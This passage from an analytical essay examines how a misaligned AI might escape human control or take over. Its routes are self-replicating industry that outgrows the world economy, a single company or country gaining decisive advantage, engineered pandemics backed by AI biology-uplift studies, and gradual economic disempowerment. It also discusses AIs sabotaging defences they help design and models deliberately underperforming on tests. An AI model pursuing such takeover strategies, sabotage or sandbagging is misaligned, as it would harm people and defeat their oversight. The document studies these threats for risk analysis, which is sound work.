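Forethought reached a similar result in 2025 with a cruder method. The ratio of output to capital in American manufacturing suggests a doubling time of about two years. Forethought assumed that better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and estimated a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

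Its second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price depends on the robot's maker being able to use an existing factory, and doubling the number of robots every few months would require building new factories at that pace. Forethought therefore raised its estimate to between one and two years, then lowered it to about a year because AI would make it cheaper to design and manage production.

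The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binder was one of two people who suggested Forethought's first method and both studies use data from the same US government agency. The main text of Forethought's note also estimates about a year for the first doublings, while the end of its appendix suggests a few years. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

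Forethought expects growth to begin before robots can do everything. AIs could direct human workers, improve firms' management, and shift people from office jobs to physical work. Together these changes might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, and eventually very small machines might replace the robots.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learned from experience. In many industries, cost halves after production has doubled a few times. On that basis, Forethought thinks the number of robots might double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. It suggests that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex physical things can copy themselves quickly, but making more robots would also require building facilities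 such as chip plants.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Most economists do not expect growth this fast. Binder objects that one well-known estimate, in which AI adds only about 1 percent to US GDP over a decade, effectively assumed that AI would not improve after 2023. He accepts that growth may be slow, but he considers a forecast of slow growth to be a prediction that AI will not automate everything, and therefore a claim about technology rather than economics.

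A model by the economists Jones and Tonetti shows how incomplete automation could hold growth back. Every task in the model is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. For example, a car factory that can make unlimited engines but only a thousand windscreens can finish only a thousand cars.

Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If machines could do 95% of tasks, everyone could work on the other 5%, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is between four and five doublings, which would take about four to five years at Binder's rate, and he expects AIs to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This answer is reasonable if people are willing to cooperate, but it would not help an AI that had killed them or was hiding from them.

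Chips could be a bottleneck for any automated economy. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that manufacturers could not double production of the most advanced chips every year with present technology. Binder answered that chip plants make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build more of them to compensate for long construction times, but he had not investigated this in detail. His tables are not well suited to settling the question, because they measure what chip plants cost and what they buy, while Lee was worried about skills that nobody has written down.

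Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since companies now make things because somebody wants them. That is a fair question about an economy that people control, but an AI that wanted more factories for its own purposes would use the goods itself, and a government in an arms race would buy weapons even without consumer demand.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes the economic theory behind some of the most dramatic forecasts, although it too expects AI to speed up progress considerably. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concludes that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely one is, which is probably the fairest short assessment of it. The tables establish that ordinary machinery running without human labour could reproduce itself in a year or two, but they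 provide no evidence about when machinery will be able to run that way.

### How long a small economy would take to catch up

Suppose that an AI-run economy produces a share s of world output and doubles every d years, while everyone else's doubles every D years. It will have caught up with the rest of the world after t years:

t = log2((1 − s)/s) / (1/d − 1/D)

The time an AI economy needs to catch up with the rest of the world is the number of doublings it is behind divided by the number it gains each year. An economy with 0.01 percent of world output, or about $10 billion a year, is 13.3 doublings behind. If it doubles every year while the rest of the world takes 30 years to double, it gains 0.97 doublings a year and catches up in about 14 years.

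| Starting share of world output | AI economy doubles every | Everyone else's doubles every | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 year | 30 years | 14 years |
| 0.01% | 2 years | 30 years | 28 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 30 years | 7 years |
| 0.0001% | 1 year | 30 years | 21 years |
| 0.01% | 1 year | 20 months | 33 years |
| 0.01% | 1 year | 1 year | never |

The starting size matters surprisingly little. An AI that began with $100 million a year instead of $10 billion would catch up only seven years later. The AI economy would also look unimportant for much of the time. In the 14-year case, it stays below 1 percent of world output for the first seven years, then goes from 10 percent to half in little more than three years.

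The last two rows are less favourable to the AI because they drop the assumption that everyone else keeps growing slowly. That assumption is hard to defend if fully automated industry is available, since people could build automated factories too, and they already own nearly all the mines, power stations and machine tools. Binder expects them to, because a state or country that banned the robots would lose profits and industrial strength to a neighbour that allowed them. If he is right, the case that an AI could start small and overtake a stagnant world is weaker.

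An AI might still narrow the gap by reinvesting all of its output while people consumed half of theirs. This is the 33-year case, which uses Binder's doubling times of one year for the AI economy and 20 months for the human one. But growth would probably reach physical limits before the AI caught up. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 10,000 times as much power as humanity uses now. If energy use grew in proportion to output, the human economy alone would need all of it after about 22 years, when the AI economy would still be less than a twentieth as large. By then the two would be competing for land and energy, and the human economy's size would give it a great advantage in any fight over them.

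A small AI economy therefore needs the rest of the world to hold back, or a technology that the rest of the world cannot match.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Exponential growth has no built-in advantage for the larger economy. If the United States and Britain both double every 30 years, the ratio between them never changes. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that after AGI a larger economy might also grow faster, because more output would pay for more AI labour, which would improve technology as well as increasing production. He represents this with the formula

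Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's output at the start, t is time and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times output, so each time output doubles, the growth rate also doubles and the next doubling takes half as long. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth until the economy approaches physical limits.

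Suppose one economy is eight times as large as another, roughly the gap between the United States and Britain. The larger one doubles in ten years and doubles again in the next five, while the smaller one grows by only a tenth over the same 15 years. The larger economy is then 29 times the size of the smaller, and after 19 years it is about 140 times the size. The leader could end up with more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anybody. Davidson suggests this would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

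If all economies follow this same formula with the same k, the largest one outgrows the others. An AI economy that began with 0.01 percent of world output would grow by only about 0.01 percent in the time that the rest of the world, trading freely, took to grow a hundredfold. To reach any given size first, it would need a k about 10,000 times as large as everyone else's. An AI starting from almost nothing would therefore need to follow a faster growth law than the rest, for example because it had much better AI than anyone else or because others refused to automate.

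Trade makes Davidson's argument harder to apply, even to a large country. If countries trade extensively, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the others. Davidson thinks America's lead in AI might raise its share that far, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

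No country can make everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to recreate the work that the Dutch company ASML does on chipmaking machines, among much else. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output to a third on both sides. He doesn't find this objection convincing, because the leading country would still be ahead after the break, and an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover its losses. The leading country could also withdraw from trade gradually.

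He takes copying more seriously. The leading country has to invent new technology, while those behind can buy its products and take them apart. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades this way. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An American AI might teach German workers to convert a German factory to make robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales.

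One reply is that copying may be too slow. If AIs were inventing things a hundred times faster than people do now, a foreign company might take months to understand a machine that was already obsolete. This delay would hold back countries that relied on unaided human engineers much more than countries with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A misaligned AI might find this easier than a democracy would, because it could refuse to sell its best machines, though it would still have to sell something to pay for materials.

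A group that outgrew the rest of the world could also set a precedent that endangers its own members. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer never to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, or a government able to stop its citizens from breaking away, could hold the winning group together. Copies of one AI with the same goals might have even less to fear from one another.

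A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever claimed the rest of the solar system would control far more energy than everyone else. Davidson is unsure whether the leader could claim a share of space much larger than its share of the economy, since other countries would see what was at stake and try to claim some too.

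This analysis does not account for war. Economic size alone does not let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's and vastly larger than North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. A country with 99 percent of world output might eventually develop a defence against nuclear weapons, but its rivals would have strong reasons to act before it did.

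### When a lead keeps widening

Sytsma's RAND report examines when leads grow and when they fade. It introduces the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance, whatever policies it adopts. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this describes an imbalance of resources and does not assume that the leader can or wants to dominate anyone. Even a small lead can become decisive through economic feedback alone.

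The model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and wear narrow the gaps. If the reinforcing effects are stronger, the gaps grow without limit; otherwise they close.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in only about 20 percent of them. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in roughly 40 to 60 percent, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investors responded. These percentages are not probabilities, because the model drew the strength of AI's self-improvement evenly from a range in which more than 60 percent of the values make a technological lead widen by itself. Self-improvement was that strong in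 96 percent of the simulations that ended with a hundredfold gap. The simulations mostly show that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be decisive if it happened.

In the remaining 4 percent, the leader pulled away more slowly, nearly always by spending its extra income on hardware. Followers could often prevent this kind of dominance even after the leader's income reached five times their own, but by then they could seldom stop a lead driven by self-improving AI. Acting early worked best in both cases.

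The report assumes that people can control their AI and deploy it reliably, so it does not model a misaligned AI. Its two blocs compete as economies with their own investors and industries, which a group of escaped AIs would lack. The report still identifies the kind of advantage such a group would need, one that grows faster than others can copy it.

### A single company with the best AI

An AI company is a more plausible starting point than a fugitive AI, because it already has money, chips and legal standing. In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. He supposes it gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then control nearly all the world's intellectual labour, adjusted for quality, but would still need factories and machines.

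The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that spent $1 trillion a year could never buy more than half of it, so it would have to build machines that multiplied very quickly. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a competitor caught up, that capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. With Binder's doubling time of one year, it would take almost nine years to reach $400 trillion.

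Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI. He later added that the race should start only after the company's AI had finished a period of rapid self-improvement, when it might design much faster machines. He said this made the company's success more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely. The company would also have to resist its own government, which would almost certainly notice a private firm acquiring a larger industrial base than most countries have.

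A company would still have some advantages over a country. It could coordinate its decisions more easily and refuse sales that would help competitors catch up. If its AI were misaligned, the AI might not need its own economy until quite late, because the company would be building one for it. That would no longer be a clear case of bypassing institutions, since the AI would have gained power by running one.

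## Biological attack and its limits

A company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would need years, and governments would see its factories being built. An epidemic could kill people far sooner, and starting one would take much less industry. Disease is also the clearest way to bypass institutions, because it harms people directly. The attacker would not need to occupy a ministry or rule a population, and dividing a government into fifty smaller ones would not protect anyone from infection.

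An AI also cannot catch the disease, but an epidemic could kill the people who run its power stations. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico had a similar advantage because they had survived smallpox as children, but the epidemic still killed many of their native allies.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer's team at RAND doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers. They instead started from the hypothesis that no scenario made AI a conclusive extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by asking whether AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. They did not examine whether an AI would be motivated to do so.

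The team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Vermeer's article in Scientific American is a little more definite and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The team thought that only the climate scenario, which involves gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, might disprove the hypothesis, but it was unclear what AI would add to it.

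The team's four requirements for extinction would be hard to meet with disease. The AI would need human helpers or very capable robots to do the physical work. It would also have to keep working after its human maintainers had died, to deal with communities the infection had missed. According to the report, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people were dead. A self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense would not have that problem, but no such AI exists yet.

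In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, objects that RAND was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its researchers. This is a good reason not to treat the three scenarios as a complete list. The objection is weaker against the obstacle RAND found, since even a very clever attacker would have to reach people who had isolated themselves.

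### Mass death, collapse and extinction

An epidemic can kill a large part of a population without destroying its institutions. European kingdoms outlasted the Black Death, which killed perhaps half the people in some regions. But social collapse, in which institutions and essential services stop working, might take fewer deaths than the Black Death caused. Waterworks, power stations and food warehouses need staff every day, and many workers might be ill, looking after relatives or too frightened to come in. The resulting shortages would kill people who had never been infected.

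Extinction is much harder to cause. If a few thousand people could revive the species, as Vermeer thinks, an attacker would have to kill all but a tiny fraction of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

A deadlier disease would not be enough to reach the last row, because the share of people a disease kills is the share who catch it multiplied by the share of infected people who die. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave about 8 million survivors if it never reached the most isolated 0.1 percent of humanity.

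Communities that the infection missed, such as those on an island or in a remote valley, would also have better prospects than the same number of scattered survivors. People who recovered from the disease or happened to resist it might struggle to find one another among the dead, while an isolated community would still have its families, tools and farmers. But these communities might not stay safe. According to RAND's report, a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction could come in stages.

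The Observatory also argues that to take over, an AI only has to break people's ability or will to resist, rather than kill everyone. In 1940, for example, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army then surrendered. On this view, once an AI had ended resistance, it could take as long as it liked over anything else.

That is right about the number of deaths, but Germany had an army in the country, ready to occupy it, and the Dutch commander-in-chief had the authority to order a surrender. An AI that used the threat of disease in the same way would need governments that could obey it and make others obey, so it would be capturing existing institutions through blackmail. An AI that bypassed governments would have to make them unable to act, which probably means something close to social collapse.

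### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

Governments and AI companies have mostly studied how much current models help people who want to do dangerous biology, which is a narrower question than RAND's. On written tests, the models score well above specialists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Models have improved a good deal since. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 percent on the same test, compared with 21.6 percent for experts. SecureBio found no sudden jump over the models that came just before this one.

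AI also helps beginners with work they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol as people with only the internet. Because odds differ from probability, a 10 percent success rate without AI would correspond to about 34 percent with it, not 47 percent.

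Laboratory work has given weaker results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the best models of mid-2025, with biological safeguards turned off, and half had the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

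AI may still have made a difference in the trial. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of uncertainty from a moderate handicap to a 2.6-fold improvement. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had about a one in four chance of missing even a tripling of the odds.

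Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies reached the more worrying conclusion that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute has published little about those studies, so it is hard to say why their results differ from the trial's. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide a motivated user. Expert opinion has moved in that direction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement in which an international meeting of AI experts, held in London in April 2026, warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

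In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. The same research can have peaceful purposes, so these cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. But they involved trained scientists, while most published trials test novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a continuing debate about whether AI helps novices or experts more.

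Better evidence will be hard to get. Testing whether AI could help someone make a real weapon might break national laws or international treaties, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Governments also classify much of what they know. Specialized biological design tools add uncertainty. One has designed a working virus, though it infects only bacteria, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

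These studies measure how well people do with AI help, but a misaligned AI would be directing people to do the work. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests this would be hard, since even willing beginners mostly failed with expert advice always available. But the participants had to decide what to ask. An AI directing the work could watch through a camera and correct each mistake, or recruit someone with the right training. The AI's test results might also understate its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though it had no evidence of them doing so unprompted.

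### The sixteenth century and today

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, suggests that the worst future attacks could do nearly as much harm as the Black Death or the epidemics that followed European contact in Mesoamerica. Unlike anyone in 1520, people today know that microbes cause infection and roughly how to interrupt it. Laboratories can identify a new virus within days or weeks of the first recognized cases. Regulators authorized the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

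But travel has become much faster. In the eighteenth century smallpox took almost three years to get from Mexico City to Hudson Bay. Covid reached about fifty countries within two months of the first official reports. Developing a vaccine in eleven months is remarkably fast, but that is still a very long wait during an epidemic that kills most of the people it infects.

Modern societies also depend on more specialized work. Many of the deaths in American epidemics came from hunger and neglect, when nearly everyone in a village fell ill at once. A city today has better medicine, but it has only a few days' food and depends on a power grid that most of its residents could not repair.

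Deliberate design is probably the greatest difference between an engineered pandemic and the smallpox epidemics in America. Smallpox died out wherever it ran out of people to infect, whereas an intelligent attacker could study its victims' defences and try again after a failure. The historical death rates therefore neither predict nor limit how many people an attack could kill. They include deaths from decades of war, forced labour and flight, and a designed disease could in principle be worse than any natural one. Nobody has tested how an engineered pandemic would spread, so its designers could not be sure how the pathogen would behave in billions of people.

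### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known case that defenders could keep up. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) responds to a scenario in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity in 2030, mainly with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely change. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

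An epidemic shrinks as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. Buterin supposes that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

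Measles is a good test because each case infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing that number by 18 gives one or less, so the epidemic would die out. Dividing it by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would keep spreading, but much more slowly. Buterin's conclusion therefore holds only in the upper part of his range. The factors are his guesses, though he thinks better technology could go well beyond them.

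Patel and colleagues worked out in more detail what the United States would need to hold out until drugs or vaccines were ready. For a fast-spreading disease, they recommend stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and enough equipment to clean the air in essential workplaces. To detect a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms, they propose daily genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten major international airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. They are less sure about a pathogen that persists in the environment, for which people might need sealed shelters and protective suits that nobody has tested at scale. They conclude that physical defences are plausible and within the means of a single government, but they assume that the bureaucracy would act quickly and the public would largely cooperate.

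Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and does not expect a clean victory for humanity. He argues that a high chance of partial failure would be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His plan requires that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, that the AI cannot hack all of their defences at once, and that it cannot persuade everyone that defence is unnecessary.

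The main reply is that these defences would have to be in place beforehand. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, if a friendly AI nearly as capable as the hostile one were helping. He expects no such AI to exist, because the leading companies may merge or fall too far behind, and even a six-month gap might be too large. Abram Demski, another participant in that discussion, added that if all the best AIs were misaligned and working together, people would be asking their attackers to design the defences, and the AIs could do the job badly.

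Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of whether one country could outgrow the world, doubted that the AIs could get away with this, because human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AIs left out the best ones. He also thought a six-month lag mattered little when both the defences and the takeover would take years of physical construction. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could generously fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would disagree about whether this was sabotage.

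Sabotage threatens advanced defences, such as devices that make new medicines on demand, more than it threatens filters and respirators, which people already know how to make and can test without an AI's help. For simple equipment, the greater obstacle is probably political. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. RAND was still recommending improvements in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reported on exercises whose participants proposed better biological surveillance and early warning.

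### What an attacker would gain

A successful biological attack would leave fewer people to resist an AI, but it wouldn't add any robots or power stations, and fewer people would be left to maintain the existing ones. The Comanches kept their land after the smallpox epidemic partly because Spanish Texas had too few colonists to replace them. An AI with a few thousand robots would be worse off than Spanish Texas because, unlike the colony, it would rely on the people it attacked to keep it running.

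An AI that still depended on people would probably destroy itself along with them if it launched a biological attack. Once it had a self-sufficient industry, it could survive the attack and occupy the land left empty. But if that industry were large enough, the AI might no longer need an attack to get its way. A biological attack would therefore be most useful to an AI that could survive without people but could still lose a war against them.

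Reaching that point requires mines, chip plants and large numbers of robots, which take years to build. During those years, people could install air filters and stockpile respirators, whether or not they knew what the robots were for.

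## How human institutions could lose out to AI competitors

An AI would not need a pathogen if people handed it the mines, chip plants and power stations for commercial reasons. On this last route, companies replace people because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and governments allow it because they want the revenue, so the outcome can come about without anyone planning it.

### How people would lose their leverage

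If one firm has managers approve every purchase and answer every customer, and a competitor selling the same thing leaves both jobs to AI, the competitor can quote a price within seconds and pays far fewer salaries. Customers and investors move to the competitor, and the first firm has to copy it or close. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that this pressure applies to decisions as well as to labour. A firm might prefer to keep people in charge, but people decide so much more slowly than machines that they would delay the rest of its work, and its competitors might have fewer scruples about handing decisions to AI.

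At first, AIs would probably work with people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects unaided people to lose out initially to teams of people and AI assistants. Taking an assistant's advice is not wrong in itself, but if people who rely on one develop a distorted picture of the world, or act on values that are not really their own, economically important work could gradually diverge from what people want even while people still do some of it.

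Governments would come to need people less too. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government's income would no longer depend on whether its citizens were healthy, educated or cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing their people. Such governments can more easily ignore their citizens. A government with AI police would also have less reason to fear them.

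The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about the rich. Owners of capital have always needed other people's skills and labour, and he thinks capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Advanced economies built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolution. An elite that no longer needed workers would have little reason to pay for public education or a universal basic income. Carvalho also suggests that people who expect AI to outcompete them may stop learning new skills, which would make them easier to replace. He presents all this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

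The main point Kulveit and colleagues add is that these losses reinforce one another. Voters can normally use the state to correct the economy, as they did when they limited working hours. That becomes harder if the state depends on taxes from AI companies and voters get most of their news and conversation from AI.

### Economic displacement and the production web

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda by Critch and Krueger (2020), describes an earlier version of this scenario. Idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other autonomous corporations later take up mining, drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. If some combination of these corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, people lose the leverage they had as trading partners.

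Critch and Krueger call an AI technology prepotent if it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. The machine economy could be prepotent as a whole even if each company in it were weak. Its waste or resource use would then endanger people unless the leading corporations agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for people who had nothing to sell them. No single person or firm would have decided to create it, so nobody in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

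Critch developed the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells the story of a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate most outcompete the rest. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they retire nearly all their workers on generous terms. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes a legal case against them hard to bring. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people can tell, the factories are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

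Critch then varies the story. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules and the stricter countries give way. Officials could then shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough unless something also reduced the competitive pressure.

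One objection is that these companies' AIs would have to be misaligned in the ordinary way. A company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would not pursue production for its own sake. Its AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board, and if food or clean air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

A reply is that the boards themselves would tell the AI to stop consulting them, because consultations slow the company down and its competitors no longer hold them. All the boards might prefer a slower pace and still fail to agree on one. Small errors would also accumulate. If an AI preserved 99.99 percent of what its owners wanted at each step, and the losses compounded, it would preserve only 37 percent after 10,000 steps. Owners could believably lose track of their companies this way, but it is less believable that they would still fail to act as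 they ran out of food.

Critch later offered an explanation in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He expects 1 to 10 percent of people to accept an economy that stops serving humans, and to gain power as it develops until AIs replace them too. He calls their attitude "successionism" and the process "industrial dehumanization". This could happen even if the AIs were perfectly obedient, because some of their owners would not mind the result. Critch bases this partly on a guess, drawn from conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, that 1 to 10 percent of AI developers feel this way.

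Critch gave humanity about an 85 percent chance of dying out by 2050, including 35 percent from losing control of one of the first very capable AIs and 50 percent from industrial dehumanization. These figures are extreme even among people who worry about AI. He proposes strengthening industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that they have the money and motive to lobby for human survival. A commenter asked how such industries could keep their political protection once people had no economic or military power to enforce it. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said people must therefore keep some of that power.

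| Account | What drives it | Could the machines do without people? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Autonomous corporations outcompete human ones | Yes | Pollution or lost resources may kill everyone |
| Production web, 2021 | Pressure to produce more | Yes | Extinction |
| Industrial dehumanization, 2024 | The same pressure, plus owners who accept extinction | Yes | Extinction, probably by 2050 |
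| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Firms, states and cultures stop needing most people | Not necessarily | People lose influence and may not survive |

The first three accounts require a machine economy that can make everything it needs, which Lee thinks is probably decades away. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could begin much earlier, because a government can stop depending on most of its citizens while AIs still depend on some of them.

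### What a cheap robot would do to wages

People could lose some of their leverage if robots drive down wages. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works for 24,000 hours, or a little over three years at 20 hours a day. Its purchase price works out to $1.25 per hour, compared with the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. If the robot does a job as well as a person and anyone can buy one, employers have no financial reason to pay a person much more than $1.25 an hour for that job.

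Other costs would raise this limit. Electricity might add 8 cents an hour if the robot draws 500 watts and power costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. If repairs over the robot's lifetime cost as much as the robot itself, the limit rises to about $2.58 an hour. If the robot also works at only half a person's speed, as the founder of UBTech estimates for today's humanoids, the limit rises to about $5.15. The computers that control the robot would raise it further, and they may be expensive at first.

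The hourly cost of a robot depends most on its durability. A $30,000 robot that wore out after 2,400 hours would cost $12.50 an hour before power and repairs, and many people would work for less. *How much will robots cost in the future*, from RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological disruption, describes a hypothetical $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years, which comes to 25 cents an hour. The forecast assumes that robots will build the robots, mine the materials and generate the power.

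Wages would fall to this level only as manufacturers built more robots and their price dropped. While robots were scarce, their owners could charge almost as much as a person's wage. In office work, the limit on wages is the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. That cost would also be above zero, because the computers could be doing something else.

The history of automation seems to count against this argument, but earlier machines each did only a limited range of tasks. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation without the lasting mass unemployment that many people feared. Most economists conclude that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to tasks that machines could not do, whereas a machine that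 can do everything a person can would be able to take the new jobs as well.

### Why gains from trade may not provide a living

Economists often reply with the theory of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 circuit boards or 20 meals, while a person can make one board or two meals. The machine's owner gives up five boards for each meal the machine makes, while the person gives up only half a board. If the owner and the person trade at two boards per meal, the person can spend the hour cooking two meals and trade them for four boards, instead of making one board. The owner gets the two meals for four boards instead of giving up ten.

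So the person will always have something worth selling. But the machine could make those two meals in six minutes. If an hour of its time costs $1.25, its owner will pay no more than 12.5 cents for an hour of the person's work. In theory, people will be at least as well off as they would be without trade, but 12.5 cents may not buy enough food.

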